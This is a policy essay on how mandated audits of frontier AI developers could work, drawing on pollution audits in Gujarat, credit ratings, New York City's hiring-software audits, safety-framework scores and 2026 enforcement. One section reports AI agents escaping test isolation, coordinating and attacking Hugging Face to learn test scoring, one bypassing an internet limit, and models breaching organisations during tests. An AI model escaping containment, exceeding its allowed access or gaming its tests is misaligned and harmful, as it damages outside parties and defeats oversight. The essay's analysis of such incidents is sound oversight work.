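In 1996 the state's High Court ordered highly polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor spends about a day at the factory in each of three seasons, measures the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney smoke, and sends a report to the state's pollution regulator. As under the Illinois AI law, the company chooses and pays the auditor.

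Under safeguards the court added, an audit firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row and could lose its certificate for filing false reports. Even so, regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, but doing the tests properly at a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

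The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers picked about half of them at random for a new system, which ran for two years and differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the tests and a modest profit.
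- Technicians from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the technicians'. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the worst quarter 35,000.

The other factories kept the old system. Late in the second year, the technicians also made surprise visits to a sample of them, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the truth under both systems.

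Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust) in boiler smoke, while the technicians found that 59 percent did. Auditors seem to have invented readings slightly below the limit, which would draw less attention than very low ones. The table shows how many readings fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit.

| Particulate readings just under the limit | Old system | New system |
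|---|---|---|
| Reported by auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Found by technicians | 19% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit under the old system, compared with about 5 percent under the new one. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

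About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system than at the others. A standard deviation measures how widely readings usually spread around their average. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the gap. Capping the top 1 percent of readings shrinks it to 0.11, though the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

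Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because honest reports led factories to clean up only where a bad report could shut them down. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in under 10 percent of cases when its inspectors found a factory less than 1.5 times over the limit, and in more than 70 percent when the factory was above ten times the limit.

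Duflo and colleagues also estimated whether the reform was worth its cost, which could not be determined from the studies of privacy and accounting rules. They put the extra cost at about $1,300 per factory and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300. If the cost estimate is right, the benefit could be 80 percent smaller and still exceed the cost. But they call these numbers "far from definitive", partly because they counted only the price of pollution-control equipment among the costs of cutting pollution.

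### Four changes in one package

The researchers made all four changes together because they had too few factories to test each one separately, and because some of the changes would probably fail alone. Auditors paid a higher fee without re-checks could have kept the extra money or passed some of it back to the factory. Re-checks without random assignment would still have let auditors attract clients with a reputation for leniency. Random assignment at the old price would have left auditors unable to afford the tests.

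The experiment therefore can't show how much any one change contributed, or whether three of the four would have worked as well. A legislator who adopts only the re-checks can't assume that false reports would fall by 80 percent.

There are hints about the separate effects of the accuracy bonus and the re-checks. Reported pollution had been falling at factories under the new system, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. Nothing similar happened under the old system. But the researchers also showed each auditor how the bonus formula would have scored its first-year readings, so the auditors may have responded partly to learning how closely they were being watched. At factories under the old system, auditors reported more accurately if technicians had recently re-checked another of their clients, perhaps because they realised any client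 could be re-checked.

Two years is also a short time. Technicians who kept meeting the same auditors might eventually start colluding with them.

### Doubling inspections

At the same time, the same team tested the simpler idea of sending government inspectors to factories in Gujarat more often. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), they doubled the inspection rate at some factories and required the regulator to choose the extra visits at random. Those factories complied only slightly more.

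Random inspections found fewer extreme polluters than the ones inspectors chose, because the regulator was already concentrating on the factories it suspected most. Half of the factories got fewer than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might get ten. In a model fitted to the experiment, inspections the regulator chose cut pollution by an estimated three times as much as the same number of random ones. The study also found that the regulator's information was poor, so better monitoring would have reduced pollution further.

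Random checks worked on auditors but hardly worked on factories, probably because false readings were common and extreme polluters were rare. If an auditor invents 30 of its 100 readings, repeating 20 at random will expose about six. If five factories in 100 are extreme polluters, 20 random inspections will find only one on average, while an inspector who is good at guessing which factories pollute most might find all five.

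AI auditors face a similar choice about where to look. Auditors in Illinois won't choose which companies to audit, but they will have to decide which safeguards and records to spend the most time on. Doubling the hours would achieve little if the extra time went to files that were already in order. The developer's engineers probably know where the weak points are, but the company may prefer the auditor to look elsewhere.

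### Credit ratings and factory audits

Outside Gujarat, most of the evidence comes from observing auditors without changing their incentives. Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds, are a useful case because their customers changed. Investors used to pay for ratings, but Moody's began charging borrowers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974.

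Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's ratings were higher while only Moody's charged borrowers. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. A general change in the bond market should have moved both agencies' ratings, so the change in who paid S&P is the likely cause. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, which saved a borrower roughly $51,000 a year in interest. The journal version (2012) reports that ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or had weaker credit.

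Higher ratings may also be more accurate, however. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies paid by borrowers became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults, relative to agencies paid by investors. It suggests that borrowers share more private information with an agency when they have a contract with it. S&P may have been too harsh before 1974 because it had too little information. Better information might have improved ratings in general while large fees inflated some of them.

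Information matters at least as much in AI, where an auditor may need access to staff, internal records and the model itself. But a law can require a developer to give that access without letting it choose or pay the auditor.

An auditor can still be biased when someone other than the audited company pays. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) found that a rating is likely to lean towards what the paying investor wants, unless sophisticated investors in the rated company are watching. If hospitals paid for AI audits, a hospital that had already bought a system might also welcome a favourable report on it.

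Clothing brands and other companies that buy from distant factories often commission audits of working conditions there. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*. According to their summary, auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid than when the buyer did, and also when the audit team had visited the supplier before or had less training or experience. Nobody re-checked the factories, so the study can't prove that violations went unreported. Suppliers that pay for their own audits might run better factories.

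The pattern does fit other research. Short and Toffel's *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring* reviews studies of financial auditors, supply-chain auditors and private monitors of government rules. It finds that auditors were more lenient when they had a long relationship with the company, could sell it other services or faced more competition. The competition finding complicates AI policy because more audit firms should lower the price of an audit, but they also give a developer more chances to find a lenient one.

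### What could work for AI

These studies support four design features. Only the Gujarat experiment tested any of them by random assignment, and it tested them as a package.

| Feature | Evidence | Possible version for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else chooses the auditor | Part of the Gujarat package | A public body assigns an auditor from an approved list |
| The audited company doesn't pay the auditor directly | Part of the Gujarat package; S&P's ratings rose when borrowers paid; auditors reported fewer violations when suppliers paid | Developers pay into a public fund, which pays auditors a set fee |
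| An outsider re-checks some of the work | Part of the Gujarat package, with a hint of a separate effect | Another team repeats a random fifth of the tests in each audit |
| False reports and bad results have consequences | Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began; only factories facing harsh penalties cleaned up | Loss of accreditation for dishonest auditors, serious penalties for developers |

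A public fund is probably the easiest to copy. Illinois could add the price of the audit to the fees it will already collect from large developers. Setting the fee is harder. In Gujarat the researchers could look up what it cost to test a sample of water, but nobody has a price list for a good AI audit. If the fee is too low, auditors will skip work, and if it is too high, they will be overpaid.

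AI audits are harder to re-check, because AI has no equivalent of a chimney reading. Suppose an auditor reports that a model's safeguards blocked 95 of 100 attempts to get help with malware. A model's answers vary, so a second team may get a different score. If the true rate is 95 percent, two honest tests of 100 attempts will typically differ by about 3 percentage points. With 1,000 attempts in each test, the typical gap shrinks to about 1 point, and a re-check could expose invented figures. If testing accounted for half the cost of a $10 million audit, repeating a fifth of the tests would add about $1 million.

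But repeating an auditor's attacks doesn't show whether they were any good, so an auditor that made 1,000 weak attacks on the safeguards would pass. A second team could try its own attacks, but if it succeeded where the auditor had failed, it would be hard to say whether the auditor had been dishonest, lazy or just less inventive. In Gujarat, by contrast, auditors and technicians used the same standard methods, and the law set the pollution limits.

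Planting a fault would avoid part of this problem. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which an employer secretly changes something at random and sees whether the monitor reports it. An AI regulator could have a developer switch off one safeguard in a test copy of its model and see whether the auditor notices. The regulator would then know what the auditor should find, but the developer would have to keep the secret from an auditor it may want to help. The test would also cover only dangers that somebody already understood.

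Other parts of an AI audit do resemble a simple reading. A second auditor can check the same records to see whether a required test took place before a release, or whether only approved staff could copy the model's weights. Such re-checks should work well to keep auditors honest about whether a developer followed its own framework, even if that framework was weak.

The shortage of auditors makes it harder to punish a bad one. In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 audit firms were working, so the regulator could have dropped several. If only four firms could audit AI developers, banning one would remove a quarter of them, and all four would know the regulator was reluctant to do it. One advantage of a small market is that a well-known auditor has more of a reputation to lose. But Duflo and colleagues doubt that reputation is enough without oversight, given the recent history of concentrated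 audit and rating markets in the United States.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees American accounting firms. They also want many more auditors, standard contract terms to stop developers shopping for lenient auditors, and urgent work on other ways of paying auditors. Some of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they may gain from a larger market. Developers, they write, can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use confidential information. If a public body assigned auditors before the market grew, new firms would add capacity without giving developers more choice of auditor.

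Assignments would probably have to last more than a year, because an auditor needs time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer terms for cases like this, although the factory studies found more leniency when auditors returned to the same place. A fixed term followed by a change of auditor is a reasonable compromise, but it won't be enough alone, since Gujarat's auditors were inventing readings when a three-year limit was already in force.

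Legislators should be wary of copying the accuracy bonus now, because it works only when both sides know what to measure. Where standards are unsettled, it would reward auditors for running whatever tests they expected the second team to run, and an auditor that found a new kind of danger might lose money for disagreeing with that team. Illinois's ban on tying the fee to the audit's result might also rule out the bonus. A safer rule for the first few years would punish auditors for inventing or hiding evidence, but not for honest differences of judgement.

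A truthful report still needs someone to act on it. Gujarat's regulator gave factories slightly over the pollution limit little reason to change. Illinois's small fines give a large developer about as little reason, unless the published report drives away customers.

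## What checks on AI systems have found so far

In Gujarat, researchers could compare an auditor's report with the smoke from the factory's chimney. The report was an output of the audit rule, and cleaner smoke was the outcome the court wanted. Checks on AI systems also have outputs, such as published safety frameworks, posted audits and incident reports. Their outcomes are hazards found, systems fixed and harm avoided. Outputs are easier to count than outcomes, so a law can look successful when it has produced only documents.

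Some developers invited outsiders to test their models before any law required it, so those testers' findings can't be credited to a mandate.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City has the longest record with a compulsory AI audit. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers to hire an independent auditor every year if they rely on certain software to choose among job applicants. The auditor calculates how often the software favours people of each sex and race. The employer must post a summary online and tell applicants that it uses the software. The law addresses discrimination rather than catastrophe, but like the Illinois law, it requires companies to hire their own auditors and publish the results.

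The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio. If the software passes 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, women pass at 80 percent of the men's rate, a ratio of 0.8. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum. Under city guidance, employers don't have to act on a bad result, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. The law therefore requires an audit, but any change depends on employers being embarrassed by the results or applicants being wary of them.

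For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students looked for audits from 391 employers, as a job seeker might, about five months after the law took effect. They found audits from only 18 employers and notices from 13. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer broke the law, a situation the study calls "null compliance". Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Software that merely informs a human decision may fall outside it, so two employers can use the same product but only one be required to have an audit. Some employers may not use such software at all, and others may have bought an audit and kept it private.

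An employer that does not publish an audit also risks little. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, while a discrimination case that used a published audit as evidence could cost far more. In December 2025 New York State amended its human rights law to recognise claims over unintended discriminatory effects, although its courts had largely accepted such claims already. The risk of being sued gives employers good reason to fix a biased tool, but also to avoid publishing evidence of its bias.

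For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 in all, from 31 organisations. Two of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination. In 53 percent of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is roughly consistent with the students' smaller collection, in which 96 percent of ratios were above 0.8. The earlier reports contained about 30 ratios each, covering many groups and combinations of groups, so if 4 percent of ratios are low, a typical report will contain about one. Some ratios will also be low by chance, especially for small groups, and a single low ratio is therefore weak evidence that a tool discriminates.

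High ratios are weak evidence too, because 83 percent of the audits lacked the sex or race of some applicants. For example, if the software passes 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.9. But if it also rejected 20 women who didn't state their sex, the women's true rate is 45 out of 120 and the ratio is 0.75. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that, in the worst case, 70 percent of the reported ratios could really be below 0.8. If the applicants with missing data had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure would be 28 percent.

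Some audits hardly examined the tool. The law lets an auditor use test data when there are too few real applications, and at least one audit used randomly generated scores. Employers may also rely on data pooled from other companies, so an audit may include few or none of the employer's own applicants. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

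New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the city's AI hiring law mainly by waiting for complaints. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had found one problem in the audits posted by 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline to complain about hiring software, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. The department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

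New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has since become more aggressive. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) describes its new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists, and a policy statement warning companies about algorithms that harm workers. In September, the department announced its record settlement, $131.5 million from the delivery company DoorDash over couriers' pay. Unlike couriers, who can check their payslips, rejected job applicants usually can't tell whether software was responsible, so to enforce the city's law on hiring software, the department would have to look for violations itself.

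After more than three years, nobody can say whether the law has reduced discrimination. Its worst fault is that companies can escape it by describing their decision-making differently. Developers can't escape the frontier AI laws this way, because the thresholds depend on computing power and revenue. However, outsiders often can't see how much computing a developer used.

### California's first year

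California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, but most of its results are confidential. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* explains that these summaries are confidential. When the article appeared in early 2026, the office hadn't yet released its official reporting system and was giving developers contact details instead.

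State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, said in February that it was too soon to judge the law's effectiveness, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). That is still largely true in December. The state's first anonymised summary of incident reports is due in January, and no fine under the law appears to have been announced. Officials may have questioned a developer about a filing and prompted a fix, but the public has no way to know. SB 53 also leaves out the outside audits included in Wiener's earlier bill, so nobody independent has to check the filings.

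### Scoring the safety frameworks

The frameworks are public, so outsiders can at least read what each company has promised. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve of them on 65 criteria based on practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The companies had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish frameworks, before any American state required it.

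Each company received a score from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion. A framework got 0 if it didn't mention the subject, 25 if it covered the subject partially, and 100 only if it was exemplary. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". One researcher did the initial scoring in three of the four areas, another did the fourth, and two more reviewed all the scores for consistency.

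| Area | What the criteria cover | Median score | Score for combining every company's best practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Finding possible dangers and working out how they would cause harm | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Deciding how much risk is acceptable and which test results should trigger action | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards against theft, misuse and loss of control | 21% | 54% |
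| Risk governance | Who makes decisions and who checks them | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | | 18% | 54% |

Of the twelve companies, Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33 percent, and Cohere scored lowest with 8 percent. No company scored above 10 percent on having a process to discover kinds of danger that nobody had listed, and seven scored zero on internal audit. A company that adopted every practice that at least one competitor already had would score 54 percent, three times the median. This is good evidence that most companies could promise much more without inventing new practices.

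The study measures documents, so a score of 34 percent doesn't mean that a company is 34 percent safe. A company may do more or less than it writes down. For example, xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card (a public summary of a model's abilities and test results), although its framework promised to share such results. The scores also depend more on whether a company makes a promise than on how good the promise is. A company could earn credit for setting a danger threshold that was far too high, or for hiring an auditor who knew little about AI.

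The ranking also depends on what the scorer counts. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent. AI Lab Watch, a project that also looks at research and other evidence, gave Meta 5 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent. SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the framework that the study scored, so its score is out of date.

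These limits matter for SB 53, which fines large developers that break their own frameworks. A company can't easily break a promise to "consider" pausing, and Stelling and colleagues note that the meaning of a violation is legally unclear. If regulators used the scores as a target, companies would probably just write longer frameworks, another case of proxy compliance. The scores would be more useful as a baseline. The researchers intend to keep their method fixed, so scoring the frameworks again could show whether the promises became firmer after the state laws took effect.

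### The European Commission's questions

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and used it within the month. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it sent developers two sets of formal questions. One set covered security, independent testing and the monitoring of models after release, and went to developers of some of the most advanced models, among others. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the Commission. The Commission can fine developers for false or incomplete answers, and can evaluate a model itself if the answers are inadequate.

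The European Commission's safety questions followed incidents in which models got out of their test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). In October, cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. The Commission was still reviewing replies on 11 October, and the questions are not findings of a breach, as Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) points out. So far, the EU's enforcement has not led to any publicly known fix.

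The second set of questions is still encouraging evidence for a mandate, because the Commission used its legal power to send it only to companies that had not cooperated informally.

A regulator with legal power may still be unable to test a model. In May, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model without getting access to it. OpenAI had voluntarily offered access to a cybersecurity model. Only Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models by agreement with developers, had tested Mythos directly. The comparison is a little unfair because the Commission's enforcement powers hadn't started. But it suggests that developers give access more readily to testers with the staff and secure facilities to do the work. The Commission is now building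 its own test facilities.

### Faults that outside testers found

Voluntary testing has the clearest record of finding faults that were then fixed. OpenAI described one case in September 2025 in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's counterpart to AISI, found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites on a person's behalf. In some circumstances, an attacker could have used the flaws to take control of the session and impersonate the user. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. AISI tested the same product's safeguards against biological misuse and sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports, some of which led to changes.

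Anthropic gave a similar account that month. The government testers, it said, had found a general way around the safeguards on its Claude models, and the company redesigned part of the system instead of only fixing the specific flaw.

These count as outcomes because outside testers found hazards and the developers fixed them. They also show part of what would have happened without outside testing, since both companies had tested these safeguards themselves and missed the faults. Outside testers can evidently find flaws that a capable and motivated developer overlooks. How much harm the fixes prevented is unknown, because an attacker might have found the flaws soon afterwards or not at all.

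Both accounts come from the developers, though, and companies have more reason to announce faults they fixed than faults they left alone. When testing is voluntary, testers also depend on developers to invite them back. In Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". If testers are holding back, the public record understates what they found. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking developers to give outside testers the same access as their own safety staff and to leave testers in full control of what they publish.

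### When the test caused the harm

Some of the most serious AI incidents of 2026 happened during safety testing. From 11 to 13 July, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

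METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, then investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers. This kind of explanation could help other developers design better tests, but METR was investigating after the damage rather than inspecting for safety beforehand.

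The problem continued after the investigation. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September another of its agents bypassed a limit on internet access during training, and the company stopped that run and announced a wider pause, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

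Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

A test of hacking ability requires a model to try to hack something, so a fault in the barrier around the test can lead to a real attack. If one such test in 200 escaped and did $10 million of damage, each test would cost outsiders $50,000 on average, which nobody's testing budget includes. A mandate that required many more tests without requiring secure places to run them could make the public less safe. The danger would also apply to regulators. When journalists asked in May how the Commission would protect a model it had access to, its spokesman gave no details.

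But no law caused the 2026 incidents. Neither California nor the EU had told the developers to run these particular tests, and a company selling a model that can hack would want to know how well it hacks. The escapes also revealed agent behavior that might otherwise have become clear only after customers had the agents. A mandate should therefore regulate how developers run tests as well as whether they run them. The EU already asks developers how they protect their models against risks that include the AI itself, and the state laws require developers' frameworks to cover the use of models inside the company.

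The reporting rules are poorly suited to these incidents. SB 53 defines an incident so narrowly that the developer probably did not have to report the Hugging Face attack to California, unless the agents' conduct counted as dangerous deception of the developer. The EU's rules are broader, and cash.ch reports that developers must tell the Commission about incidents immediately.

### What a mandate would add

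Mandates probably add least at companies that already invite testers. OpenAI and Anthropic did so before any American state required it, and they wrote the two highest-scoring frameworks. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, sees a risk that mandates could make testing worse. He told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law. Bauer-Kahan, by contrast, thinks strong legal requirements can prevent testing for show.

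A little evidence supports O'Shaughnessy's concern. In December 2025, the month before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework". Stelling and colleagues scored the company's existing policy instead because it was more comprehensive. The law therefore seems to have produced a second, thinner document. This did no harm as long as Anthropic kept the fuller one, but a company under pressure to cut costs might keep only the document the law requires.

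Companies can also weaken their voluntary safety commitments. Stelling and colleagues found that some had done so without a clear explanation. A draft of xAI's framework contained specific danger thresholds, which the final version left out. Grok 4 had already exceeded the draft's thresholds in cybersecurity tests. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic's new policy dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. SB 53 doesn't forbid such changes, but it requires large developers to report major ones within 30 days. This makes weakened commitments harder to hide, a modest addition to what careful developers were already doing.

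The incidents suggest a larger gap, even at those companies. Outside testing of finished models did not stop agents from escaping during the developers' own tests, and Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. A rule on how to isolate and monitor agents during testing would cover what voluntary testing did not. Developers now have a strong reason to fix this without a law, since the attacks embarrassed them and drew regulators' attention. But Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told reporters that competition pressures some companies to release products they haven't tested enough. The same pressure could make them rush the fixes.

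Mandates could add most at companies that have not voluntarily published a safety framework. Six of the companies that made the Seoul promise, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, had not published one when Stelling and colleagues scored them. Alibaba and DeepSeek had not made the promise or published a framework. The European Commission has since listed Mistral as a signatory to the EU's code of practice, which requires makers of the most advanced models to give the Commission a framework. The American laws may not cover some of the weakest performers, because several companies near the bottom of the ranking are much smaller than OpenAI and may fall below the $500 million revenue threshold.

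In a hypothetical industry of ten AI developers, seven already invite outside testers, who find four serious flaws a year at each company. A law then requires testing at all ten, and testers find 40 flaws the next year. The law led to the discovery of only 12 of them, because testers would have found the other 28 anyway, though its supporters might credit it with all 40.

If O'Shaughnessy is right and the seven careful developers cut back to the legal minimum, testers might find only three flaws at each of the ten companies. The total would be 30, two more than without the law. The three reluctant developers' systems would be safer than before, but customers of the other seven would be worse off.

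## The market for AI audits

A law that requires tests at ten developers can work only if there are enough competent testers to do them. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups called the supply of AI auditors "virtually non-existent" in a letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The groups were opposing a bill, but nobody seriously disputes that the supply is small.

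Demand is rising quickly. Illinois will require audits from 2028, and the six signatories of the White House accord promised to hire an external auditor by the end of December 2026. That promise comes from a White House statement quoted in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). (Sputnik is a Russian state outlet.)

### Who sells assurance

Several trades already sell checks on AI systems, and they vouch for different things.

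| Seller | What it can vouch for | What it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation laboratories, such as METR and Apollo Research | How a model behaved in particular tests | That the model is safe in situations nobody tested |
| Accounting and consulting firms | That a company followed its written procedures | That the procedures were good enough |
| Certification bodies | That a company manages AI in the way a published standard describes | How a particular model behaves |
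| Insurers | That they will pay for certain losses, at a stated price | Anything about losses above the policy's limit |

Evaluation laboratories know the models best. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four of them, partly to meet its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests. Goodfire's job is closer to consulting, because it will help debug models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. That leaves it badly placed to audit those models afterwards.

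Laboratories can depend on a developer for more than their fees. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. This is one of the few public figures for the cost of any part of an AI audit, and it excludes METR's staff. It is also a list price, so OpenAI may have spent less than that to run the models. The model METR used came from the same family as one that took part in the attack, so it may have shared some of that model's blind spots.

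Accounting firms, by contrast, routinely check organisations against their own written controls, which is what Illinois requires. The Malackowskis, in The Korea Times, expect these firms to hire technical staff without much trouble, but to find it harder to fit knowledge of frontier models into a method that satisfies auditing standards. They also warn that many evaluation laboratories have research relationships with the companies they would examine, and claim that Illinois forbids this. That seems too strong, because the law bars a shared financial interest, and joint research need not create one.

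Certification bodies check companies against published standards such as ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage their AI. A company that makes diagnostic software can earn the certificate by showing that someone is responsible for AI risks and reviews them regularly, but the certificate doesn't show how often the software misses a tumour.

Insurers lose money if they misjudge a risk, so they have an incentive to find faults even though they don't certify anything. The product-testing company Underwriters Laboratories began in 1894, when an insurance investigator opened a laboratory in Chicago to test electrical goods that were causing fires. AI insurers have the same incentive, but only up to the limit of the policy. If a developer has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $10 billion accident, the expected harm is $100 million a year. An insurer whose policy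 pays out at most $200 million expects to lose only $2 million a year, so it has little reason to insist on an expensive safeguard. Some insurers have asked to exclude AI risks from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues urge governments to rule on these requests quickly.

### Estimates of the market's size

In November 2024 the UK government estimated that 524 firms in Britain supplied AI assurance, employing more than 12,000 people and adding about £1 billion a year to the economy, or roughly £80,000 per worker. Only 84 of the firms specialised in assurance, so these totals depend heavily on how much of the other 440 firms' work counts as assurance. A consultancy that advises a bank on its AI policy may count as a supplier, but it probably couldn't audit a frontier developer.

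The government also said the sector could be worth more than £6.5 billion by 2035. That would take growth of about 18 percent a year for 11 years. The estimate predates all three state frontier laws, so it can't show how much business they will create. It also comes from a government that wanted the sector to grow.

Commercial forecasts deserve even less weight, because small differences in their assumptions produce large differences in the result. A forecaster who starts from a market of $1 billion and assumes growth of 15 percent a year gets $4 billion after ten years. One who also counts monitoring software, starts from $2 billion and assumes 35 percent gets $40 billion. Nobody can check the growth rate in advance, and the starting figure depends on how the forecaster defines the market. Buyers of these reports are often firms hoping to attract investors, and they prefer larger forecasts.

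The compulsory part of the market is much smaller than any of these figures. In the earlier example of ten developers, it came to $100 million a year, which counts as a cost of the law rather than a benefit.

### Who may audit

Illinois requires auditors to work consistently with generally accepted auditing standards and to have demonstrated competence, including experience with people who are expert in frontier model safety. An auditor may not share a financial interest with the developer. The Malackowskis point out that this is the entire standard, with no licence, register or disciplinary board. On a loose reading, a firm could qualify by having once worked alongside frontier safety experts.

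The law is stricter about the audit report. The auditor must explain any material departures from the law and recommend improvements where applicable. The report must also name the people who did the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, describe the method and be signed by the lead auditor. A careful reader could use these details to spot a poor audit, unless the developer has redacted them.

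California did the reverse, regulating auditors without making anyone hire them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026, described in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Under the first, AB 1405, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit from 1 January 2029 without registering with the state. A covered audit is one that assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law.

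Registering takes paperwork but no exam. Applicants list the laws they audit against, their certifications and their operating procedures, and must then keep their audit reports for ten years, according to Mondaq. The rules on independence are more demanding:

- An auditor can't take a job if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity.
- It can't review its own earlier work.
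- It can't assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the previous 12 months.
- It can't seek or accept employment with the company while taking part in the audit.

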